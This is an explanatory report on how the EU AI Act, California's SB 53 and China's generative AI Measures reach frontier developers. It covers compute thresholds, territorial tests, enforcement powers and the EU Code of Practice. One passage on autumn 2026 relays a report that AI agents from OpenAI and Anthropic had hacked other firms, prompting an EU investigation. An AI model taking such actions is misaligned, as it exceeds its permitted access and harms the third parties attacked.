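# Which frontier AI developers the EU, California and Chinese rules reach

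## What decides whether an AI law applies to a company?

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services all put duties on the companies behind the most capable AI models, often called frontier models. Each applies only if some fact, called a connecting factor, ties the company to the law, such as where it sells, what it has trained or whom it serves. Because the three regimes use different connecting factors, a company can fall under all of them or none, and knowing where it is based is not enough to tell which apply.

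### Connecting factors

The simplest connecting factor is place of establishment, meaning that a territory's law applies to a company that has its seat or an office there. The EU AI Act uses this factor for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their own work. The Act's scope clause, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, covers deployers that are established or located in the EU. A hospital in Lyon that uses an AI system to sort patients therefore has to follow the Act, no matter who built the system.

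For companies that build general-purpose models, whether the Act applies depends instead on where they offer those models. A San Francisco developer that opens its model to customers in Germany is covered even if it has no office in Europe. Models offered free of charge in the course of business count too.

A law can also apply to a company because of something the company has done. SB 53 applies to a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model above a set size, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. A company that trains such a model is therefore regulated even if it keeps the model in-house and has no customers, though some of its duties begin only when it releases the model.

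China's rules cover the use of generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China, according to Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), as translated in AGORA. They apply to a chatbot open to anyone in Shanghai, but not to a steelmaker whose engineers use the same model for their own work and which offers nothing to the public. This test resembles sale into a market, but the two can give different results. Having one business customer in Germany may be enough to bring a company under the EU Act, while having one in China may not be enough to bring it under the Measures.

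Size thresholds don't tie a company to a place and only narrow the group of companies that some other factor has already brought under a law. Suppose two developers each train a model large enough for SB 53, and one earned $100 million last year while the other earned $2 billion. Both are frontier developers under the law, but only the second has to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, because that duty starts above $500 million in yearly revenue.

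International law leaves governments considerable room to choose among these factors. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Fourth), an influential summary of US foreign relations law, recognises a state's power to make law for conduct inside its territory and for conduct elsewhere that has a substantial effect inside it. Both passages appear on H2O's casebook page for *Chua Han Mow v. United States*. A government can justify regulating a company with no presence in the country on the basis of such effects. The EU Act similarly covers providers and deployers of AI systems based abroad where people use the system's output in the EU.

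### The three regimes

The EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks and go into many products) when they place a model on the EU market. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on that market under its own name. The Act has come into force in stages since August 2024. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, though those whose models were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Office, the regulator within the Commission, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced. Most providers must keep technical records, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of systemic-risk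 models, the most capable class, must also test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, described in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

California's Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following a year later, according to the National Law Review. The act applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a very large model. Almost all of its requirements concern disclosure. Frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish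 and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident. Developers do not need the state's permission to release a model. The Attorney General enforces the act through the courts. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have required shutdown capability and yearly outside audits, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024; the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes how much the legislature dropped.

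China's Interim Measures are the oldest of the three. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with six other central bodies on 10 July 2023, as the Library of Congress' *China* (2023) records, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that serve the public in mainland China. The duties concern content more than catastrophic risk. Providers, which in the Chinese rules means whoever offers the service, must keep prohibited political and social content out of their output, use lawfully sourced training data, label generated images and video, and handle users' complaints. A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file with the regulator.

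The Measures have no threshold of compute or revenue, so they cover many services. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), providers had completed filings for 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, and another 955 apps or functions that run on somebody else's filed model had registered with local offices. The regulator added 133 filed services in September and October. SB 53, by contrast, applies only to developers that train models with very large amounts of compute.

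### Training compute

Both the EU and California sort models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: roughly, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb puts the total for a language model at

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Hold the training text at about 17 trillion tokens, and the three legal thresholds correspond to the model sizes below. The last column assumes 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, about the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers have used for training. Real chips run well below their peak, so real training takes longer.

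| Training compute | Legal role | Parameters, at 17 trillion tokens | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU: guide to what counts as a general-purpose AI model | 1 billion | under 3 hours |
| 10^25 | EU: presumed systemic-risk model | 100 billion | about 12 days |
| 10^26 | California: frontier model | 1 trillion | about 116 days |

California's training-compute threshold is ten times the EU's upper threshold and a thousand times its lower one. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law but does not count as a frontier model under California's.

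The thresholds also differ in how strictly they apply, and the two EU figures are only presumptions. A model above 10^23 that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, normally counts as general-purpose, but the European Commission allows exceptions both above and below that threshold. A provider whose model passes 10^25 must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25. SB 53 makes no such exceptions, so any general-purpose model above 10^26 is a frontier model. The count includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by reward).

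Legislators care about what a model can do, and compute is a crude proxy for that. Its advantage is that a developer can calculate it before training starts, long before anyone can test the finished model. The figure is harder for outsiders to work out. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain complained that the heaviest EU duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check claims about compute. Their complaint seems fair, because a threshold that only the regulated company can measure depends on that company's honesty or the regulator's ability to estimate. California at least requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year from 2027 whether to change the definitions, with outside verifiability among the factors it must weigh, though only the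 legislature can adopt the changes.

### Where the developers are based

Five of the main developers are American: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google; Meta; and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. Europe has one, Mistral, in France. China has the most. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax are mainly AI companies, while Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are internet groups that develop models alongside other businesses.

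Ownership can matter as much as location. California's SB 53 adds a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates, meaning any company that controls it, that it controls, or that shares a common owner with it. A small lab whose parent has enough revenue therefore counts as a large developer if it has also trained a large enough model. In February 2026 xAI became a subsidiary of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company (Fortune, 2026), so SpaceX's revenue now counts towards the 500-million-dollar threshold for xAI.

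None of the three regimes decides whether a law applies by where the developer is based. Mistral would meet the wording of California's SB 53 if it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and Google would come under the Chinese Measures if it offered a chatbot to the public in mainland China. Where a company keeps its staff and money matters more for how a law is enforced than for whether it applies.

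### Coverage, jurisdiction and enforcement

Whether a law applies to a company involves three separate questions. Coverage is whether the law's wording includes the company. Jurisdiction, in the narrow sense, is whether a particular regulator or court has power over it. Enforcement is whether anyone can actually make it comply, or punish it for not complying. American lawyers use the corresponding terms jurisdiction to prescribe, to adjudicate and to enforce, which the American Society of International Law (ASIL) takes from the older Restatement (Third).

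Events in Europe in the autumn of 2026 show why coverage and power should be considered separately. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked other firms. Lawyers were contesting the Act's reach at the time, but by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU, according to the reporting that Uuk summarised. A regulator can request information well before a court has decided how far the law extends, and most companies with European customers will find such a request hard to ignore.

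California's law covers smaller frontier developers but gives the state little power to enforce it against them. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must publish release reports and report safety incidents, just as larger ones must. But the act's civil penalties, which only the Attorney General can seek and which are capped at $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer therefore faces no fine under the act for breaching its reporting duties, though its employees can sue if it retaliates against them for raising a covered safety concern.

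China's Measures cover foreign companies that serve users in mainland China, and the government can enforce them without making a company appear before a Chinese authority or pay anything. Under Article 20, if a service offered from abroad breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other bodies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means cutting it off from mainland users.

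Of the three, the EU has the strongest formal powers over developers based elsewhere. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model with access to its source code, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw the model, while the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers before the office, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after these powers took effect. It is less certain that the office can follow up. In May 2026 Christoph judged it badly short of resources for its mandate, with only a small unit for systemic-risk models, and cited a recommendation from Pour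 Demain that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

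## When does the EU AI Act apply to a developer based elsewhere?

The EU AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. It is harder to determine when a model reaches that market and what a developer has to do to keep it out.

### The test in Articles 2 and 3

The territorial rule is in Article 2(1)(a), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, and it relies on two terms defined in Article 3, "provider" and "placing on the market". A provider can be a company, a person, a public authority or any other body. It places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU, which means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or free.

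These definitions are abstract, and the Act adds only a little to them. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front, mentions software libraries, direct downloads, physical copies and application programming interfaces (APIs), through which a customer's software sends requests to a model running on the developer's machines. The fuller list is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), dated 18 July 2025. A developer places a model on the market when it first does any of the following for the EU:

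- opens access through an API or a cloud computing service
- uploads the model to a public catalogue or repository for download, or puts it in a software library
- copies it onto a customer's own servers, or hands over a physical copy
- builds it into a chatbot on the web or a mobile app in an app store

The list also has an entry for some in-house uses, where a model's work feeds a product or service for other people.

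A developer cannot avoid the Act's rules on models by offering its model only through its own chatbot or app. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is roughly the model plus an interface and whatever else makes it usable. Under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and offers that system has also placed the model on the market, so it has the duties for both models and systems.

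The Act can also apply to an American lab because of what a customer does. For example, the lab might supply a model to a firm in Toronto, which builds an app on it and launches the app in Germany. The European Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market when the app launches there, and treats the lab as its provider, unless the lab has clearly ruled out use in the EU. If a lab sells without territorial limits, a customer's launch date may therefore determine when the lab becomes a provider.

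Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the draft guidelines did not mention the EU in every example, so a reader could have taken some of them to cover an upload or an API launch anywhere in the world. The final version ties each example to the EU market.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a lab that prefers another reading should expect to defend it in court. The download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the publication date as 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one passage and to 18 July 2026 in another. These dates are probably errors rather than signs of a newer version, since the content it describes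 matches the 2025 text, including the compute threshold.

### One placement per model

The Act defines "placing on the market" as first making a model available on the EU market, so a developer places each model on the market only once, for the whole EU. A developer that launches a model in France in March and in Spain a year later places it on the market in March.

It therefore matters where one model ends and the next begins. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities. It treats everything the provider later does to the model, including fine-tuning after release, as part of the same model. On this reading, a lab that improves an old base model and sells the result under a new version number has not placed a new model on the market. To do that, it would have to start again with a new pre-training run.

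Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extension covers a model for its whole life, so a lab that kept fine-tuning a base model from early 2025 could keep the later deadline for a product that users would regard as new. These providers also do not have to retrain a model, or make it unlearn material, where that is impossible for actions already taken, where information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving it would be disproportionately hard. They must disclose and justify such gaps.

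### Which models count

Every frontier developer's flagship model easily exceeds the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 operations. The European Commission based this figure on recital 98, which treats a billion parameters as a sign of generality. The Commission changed the figure after consultation because the smaller models among its earlier examples had come from academic and non-profit research groups.

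The range of tasks a model can perform matters more than the number of operations used to train it. A model that can only transcribe speech, or only sharpen images, falls outside the category even if it was trained with 10^24 operations and so passes the numerical test.

The legal test for the upper threshold, set out in Article 51 and reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training compute exceeds 10^25. This cumulative count includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that the developer keeps private, even samples it later discards. It excludes safety evaluations and experiments whose results the developer discards. If a model is distilled, meaning that a larger "parent"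 model is used to teach it, the count also excludes the compute that trained the parent. A distilled model can therefore be considerably stronger than its own compute suggests.

Providers may estimate training compute by tracking their chips or by calculating from the model's design, and the European Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent of the reported number. A model with an estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 floating-point operations could therefore exceed the 10^25 threshold even if the estimate is within that margin.

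### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10^25 training operations or of learning that it will, whichever comes first. Because labs reserve chips long before a large training run, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts and to notify it then if the estimate is over the threshold. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute, since later fine-tuning can push the model over. In the notification, the provider gives the number of operations to two significant figures and explains how it calculated that number.

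A provider that contests the presumption must do so in the notification, and the burden of proof is on the provider. It would usually argue that the model is not among the most advanced, using benchmark results or forecasts as evidence. Safeguards do not help its case, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to manage. The duties apply from the time the model crosses the threshold, including while the Commission considers the argument. They continue if the Commission rejects it, and if the Commission accepts it, they end on the day the provider is told.

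The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if it was trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations, or if its provider successfully rebutted the presumption of systemic risk. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach in Europe. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A foreign developer with a cheap, popular model could meet that criterion without a very large training run. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only if it has new reasons.

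If a provider's model crosses 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute and the provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk, apply the duties from the date it crossed the threshold, and fine the provider for failing to notify.

The 10^25 threshold is becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, traced it to the technology of 2023 and expected tens of models to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but as of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one. It had made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission can change the threshold on its own through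 a delegated act, without reopening the law.

Until the threshold changes, a provider whose model is above 10^25 FLOP but well behind the most advanced models can avoid the systemic-risk obligations only through rebuttal. The European Commission accepts that the bar for "most advanced" will rise as models improve, so a model just above the threshold has a better case now than it would have had in 2024. But each rebuttal takes work from the provider and from an AI Office that was already short of staff, so rebuttal is a poor substitute for a better threshold.

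### The authorised representative

Article 54 requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative can be a specialist firm or the developer's own EU subsidiary. Under a written mandate, it checks that the developer has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of that documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, and answers the AI Office's requests. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

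Either the provider or its representative can file the paperwork, which goes through EU SEND, a secure online platform. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, these filings include notifications of systemic-risk models, reports of serious incidents and, from companies that have not signed the Code of Practice, explanations of how they intend to comply.

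The representative gives the AI Office a contact in Europe. However, the fines in Article 101 fall on the provider, so appointing a representative does little to help collect them from a lab with no European assets.

Some developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, need no representative. The exemption covers models that have a free and open-source licence and whose parameters, architecture and usage information are public. It also removes the duty to keep technical documentation, but developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Systemic-risk models do not qualify. The European Commission does not count a licence as free and open-source if it limits use to research, requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, or requires payment for commercial use.

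### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to December 2027 and August 2028. For model developers, including those based abroad, it does not change the territorial test in Article 2(1), the definitions of provider and placing on the market, Articles 51 to 55, the fines for model providers or any of the three dates for the model rules.

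It does change who supervises the products built on those models. The AI Office alone now supervises most AI systems made by the company that developed the underlying model, or by another company in the same group. An American lab that offers a chatbot in Europe will mostly deal with one regulator for both the model and the chatbot, whereas national authorities might otherwise have supervised the chatbot. For these systems, the AI Office gains the power to inspect premises and to impose periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or worldwide turnover per day. It can enter and search only premises in the EU, so that power matters less to a lab that has none there.

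The package also gave providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video until 2 December 2026 to make their output detectable as AI-generated, if those systems were on the market before 2 August 2026. This deadline affects most foreign chatbot makers. The duty depends on what the system generates, and it applies however much compute was used to train the model.

### An American lab selling API access in France

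Suppose a lab in Seattle plans a language model for 2027. It expects training to take 4 × 10^25 operations and wants to sell API access to French software companies that summer.

The lab's first duty arises at the planning stage. The estimate is four times the upper threshold, so on the Commission's reading the lab has two weeks to notify, perhaps half a year before any French company can use the model. The Act defines a provider as somebody who places a model on the market, which this lab has not yet done, but the Commission expects notification from anyone training or planning such a model with a view to placing it on the market. A lab that had not yet decided whether to sell in Europe could reasonably argue that it had nothing to notify, but not if French customers were already waiting.

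Before the launch, the lab appoints its representative and meets the other duties of a systemic-risk provider, including preparing technical documentation and protecting the model against theft. When the first French company gets access, the lab has placed the model on the market for the whole EU. If that company builds a legal research tool on the API and sells it, the company is the provider of the tool and the lab remains the provider of the model.

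Small changes to the facts alter the result:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The lab charges nothing during a launch promotion | No difference, because free supply in the course of business counts |
| Training takes 6 × 10^24 operations | No notification or systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates the model; the lab still needs a representative |
| Training takes 6 × 10^24 operations, and the lab publishes the model under a free and open-source licence | No representative or technical documentation; the copyright policy and training-data summary remain |
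| The lab had already sold access to the model in France in May 2025 | The lab has until 2 August 2027 to comply |
| The lab sells only to a Canadian firm, whose app later launches in France | The lab becomes the provider when the app launches, unless it has clearly excluded the EU |

### Keeping a model out of the EU

The model rules apply to each model separately, and they don't cover a model that the developer never supplies to the EU market. If the Seattle lab sold one model in France and held back another, the rules would apply only to the first.

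Companies have kept AI products out of Europe several times, usually because of laws other than the AI Act. Google opened its chatbot Bard to American and British users in March 2023 but to EU users only in July, after questions from Ireland's data protection regulator. In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features from the EU that year, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large platforms. It released the features there in spring 2025. A developer that delayed a model in this way would postpone its duties under the AI Act but not reduce them, because it would have to comply once it released the model in the EU.

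Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models, released in September 2024, gave no rights over the versions that handle images to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there. Meta repeated the restriction for Llama 4 in April 2025. Tencent went further with HunyuanVideo, a video generator it released in December 2024. Its licence does not cover the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and forbids the use of the model or its output there.

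According to the European Commission, a developer that supplies a model outside the EU avoids responsibility for products that other firms build on it and bring into the EU only if the developer has excluded distribution and use on the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover building the model into systems meant for the EU. If a customer ignores a valid exclusion, the customer becomes the provider.

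Tencent's licence seems to clearly exclude the EU, but Meta's does not, because it lets people there use products that contain the restricted models. An American company could build Llama 4 into an app and sell the app in Germany with Meta's permission. Under the Commission's test, Meta would seem to be the model's provider in the EU, even though it refuses to license the model directly to a German company.

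Downloads are harder to judge because a licence that excludes the EU does not stop people there from downloading the model. Uploading a model for download on the EU market counts as placing it on that market, and the guidelines do not settle whether such a licence prevents this when the file is open to everyone. They refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. Under that guide, an online offer reaches the EU market if the seller targets buyers there, and it is not enough that Europeans can open the website. A lab that excludes the EU in its licence and also blocks downloads from European addresses therefore has a strong argument that it has not placed the model on the EU market. The same reasoning should protect a lab that blocks European users from its API, even if a few get in by disguising their location.

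If a licence bars Europeans from using a model but the model reaches the EU market anyway, the developer has more obligations than if it had released the model openly. A free and open-source licence must let anyone obtain and use the model, and the European Commission gives country of origin as an example of unfair discrimination in access. A licence that excludes Europeans is therefore very unlikely to qualify. Its developer needs a representative and full technical documentation, which a developer with a truly open licence could have avoided for a model of the same size.

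A provider that withdraws a model after launch, unlike one that never offered it, has already made it available in the EU, and Articles 53 to 55 contain no clause that ends the duties when sales stop. The representative must still keep the documentation for the rest of the ten years, and the Commission can still pursue breaches from the period when the model was on sale. It is unclear how much a provider must keep doing for a model that nobody in the EU can obtain any more. The systemic-risk duties run for the model's whole life, which the Commission takes to include its use as well as its availability, so they probably continue at least while European customers still have copies of the model or products built on it.

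A developer that withholds a model from the EU can still fall under the Act as the maker or user of an AI system, because the Act covers systems whose output is used in the EU. It has no equivalent rule for models. For example, if a New York consultancy uses a chatbot that is closed to Europeans to screen job applicants for a client in Paris, the rules on AI systems may apply to that work once they take effect, but the work would not trigger the model duties. Those duties also would not apply if someone in Texas used a withheld model to break into a Dutch company's network, because the harm would be in the EU but nobody would have supplied the model to the EU market.

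## What did signing or refusing the EU Code of Practice change?

A developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must follow the AI Act whether or not it has signed the Code of Practice. Signing affects how the developer shows that it complies and how the AI Office supervises it. Most large Western developers have signed. Meta refused, xAI accepted one of the Code's three chapters, and none of the main Chinese developers appears on the Commission's list of signatories.

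### What signatories promise

The Code came out on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,400 participants in industry, academia, civil society and rightsholders' groups, according to *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gil Gasiola, 2025). The Code contains twelve commitments. Under the one on transparency, signatories fill in a standard form that documents each model. Under the one on copyright, they adopt a copyright policy, keep their web crawlers off sites that refuse them, take steps against output that copies protected works, and give rightsholders a way to complain.

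The other ten commitments form the safety and security chapter, meant for providers of systemic-risk models. These companies write a framework for assessing and reducing risks, send the AI Office a report on each model, let outside evaluators test the model in most cases, guard it against theft and report serious incidents. A company with no such model may volunteer for this chapter but must specify which of its models the chapter will cover.

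### The list of signatories

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories. Eight are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and Writer. Cohere is Canadian. Three are French (Mistral, LINAGORA and Pleias), two are German (Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs) and three are Italian (Almawave, Domyn and Fastweb). The other four are AI Studio Delta, Bria AI, Dweve and Open Hippo. xAI, named in a note below the list, signed only the safety and security chapter.

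The total was higher a year earlier. Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported in August 2025 that the first list had 26 companies. The number later rose before falling.

| Date of list | Full signatories | Change since the previous list |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 26 | First list |
| April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA joined |
| 1 August 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta joined; eight companies disappeared |
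| September 2026 | 21 | None |

Eight signatories on the European Commission's April list were missing from its list of 1 August, the day before the Commission's enforcement powers began: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. The lists contain no explanation. Signatories can withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's questions and answers on the Code, and the list covers only those that agree to be named, so a company could leave the list without withdrawing from the Code.

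These small firms most likely left because they had no general-purpose model for the Code to cover. The Commission had invited potential future providers to sign as well as existing ones, and a firm that never became a provider would have had little reason to remain a signatory once enforcement was about to start. None of the eight is a frontier developer, so their departures make almost no difference to the Code's coverage of the most capable models.

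### Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. He wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the Act requires. Meta also said the Code would hold back innovation.

Kaplan had a point that the Code goes further than the Act. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them but does not require outside evaluators, whereas the Code normally does. But this objection applies only to the safety chapter, and Meta could have signed the other two chapters without it.

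Google signed the Code even though its public view of the rules was fairly similar to Meta's. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company Alphabet, wrote that the Act and the Code risked slowing the development and use of AI in Europe, though Walker thought the final text was better than earlier drafts.

Despite releasing newer models, Meta was still missing from the list of signatories in September 2026. However, De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, reported on 1 August 2026 that Meta had accepted the separate code on labelling AI-generated content. The European Commission's first list of signatories to that code had over 180 organisations, far more than the code for models has attracted.

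xAI did the reverse of what Meta might have done, accepting the safety chapter and rejecting the rest. It announced in July 2025 that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". xAI therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Its objection did not free it from either duty.

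DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Tencent and ByteDance are not on the list. Neither are Apple and Nvidia, which also train their own models. Absence is weaker evidence of refusal than Meta's announcement, because a company may have signed without agreeing to be listed or may never have considered signing. Any of these companies that places a model on the EU market without having signed is in the same legal position as Meta.

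### The legal effect of a signature

The main benefit of signing is narrower supervision. The AI Office concentrates on whether the company keeps to the Code, and does not have to work out from scratch whether the company's own methods satisfy the Act. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised signatories more predictability and less paperwork, and said it would treat them as acting in good faith if they needed time to carry out all their commitments.

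Signing may also reduce a fine. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says it may count commitments that a company has carried out under the Code as a mitigating factor. The maximum fine is 3 percent of revenue, or 6 billion dollars on revenue of 200 billion dollars, roughly Meta's for 2025, so even a modest reduction could save a lot of money. But the Commission has not promised a specific reduction, and it has not yet set a fine from which to estimate one.

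Signing the Code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. Only harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, can do that, and the Code is a substitute until they exist. A signatory that fails to carry out its commitments can therefore still break the Act. Companies can also comply without following the Code if their own measures are good enough.

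The Commission expects a company that refuses to sign the Code to report the measures it has taken and show how they meet the Act's requirements, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's measures. The company should also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, including questions about changes made after release, because the AI Office knows less about how the company works.

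The Code requires signatories with systemic-risk models to submit their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, according to the European Commission.

| | Signed all three chapters (OpenAI) | Signed the safety chapter only (xAI) | Signed nothing (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties under the Act | All that apply to its models | All that apply to its models | All that apply to its models |
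| Showing compliance on safety | By following the Code | By following the Code | By other means |
| Showing compliance on transparency and copyright | By following the Code | By other means | By other means |
| Requests for information | Fewer expected | More expected on the two missing chapters | More expected |
| Lower fine for commitments carried out | Possible | Possible for safety commitments | Not available |

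It is unclear whether the Commission can require a company that refused to sign the Code to report on its compliance without a formal request. Orrick noted that the guidelines cite only the power to request information as a legal basis. Article 53(4) of the Act gives the Commission some support, because it obliges providers outside the Code to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission", but it sets no deadline or format. A company that sent nothing until it received a formal request would have an arguable case, though its silence would make a request more likely.

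The Commission can also approve a code by a formal implementing act, which gives the code "general validity" throughout the EU. The Act does not specify what that would mean for a company that has not signed. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, uses the same phrase for codes that companies still join voluntarily, so general validity probably would not make the Code legally binding on Meta.

### Is the Code really voluntary?

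Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's example counts against this, since it is one of the largest American developers, publicly refused to sign, and continues to operate in Europe. But the accusation has some basis, because a company that refuses must still account for its measures. The Commission suggests doing so by comparing them with the Code, so even developers that don't sign will find it hard to avoid being judged against it.

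European business leaders had a broader complaint. Shortly before the Code was published, the chief executives of companies including Airbus and BNP Paribas urged Brussels to pause because they thought unclear regulation threatened Europe's competitiveness, according to Verdict. They objected more to the Act than to the Code, and a better code would have addressed only their concern about clarity. The Commission was partly to blame for the uncertainty because it had planned to publish the Code in May 2025 but did so only about three weeks before the duties began.

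xAI rejected the Code's copyright chapter as too demanding, but groups representing authors, publishers and musicians criticized the Code that July for doing too little to protect their work from use in training.

Gil Gasiola was more favourable, and called the Code "Delayed, Yet Full of Promise". The best argument for the Code is that it explains, in terms the regulator has already accepted, how a provider can meet broad duties in the Act such as the duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. This is most useful to a small company that cannot afford to design its own compliance programme. Signing may not have required much of the biggest labs, since several had published safety frameworks before the Code existed. In July 2026, just before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work aligned with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices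 with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

The Code has also had some success in getting providers of the most advanced models to take part, which is the measure that matters most for catastrophic risk. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Commission is assessing its own project, but the list of signatories broadly supports its assessment for Western companies.

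### The first requests for information

During the first year, the AI Office could not compel anyone to answer. It relied instead on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which are informal exchanges with providers about how they assess and reduce risks. It still describes these as its first choice. In February 2026, the AI Office also set up and chaired a Signatory Taskforce, a forum for signatories that helps them apply the Code consistently (*GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, 2026).

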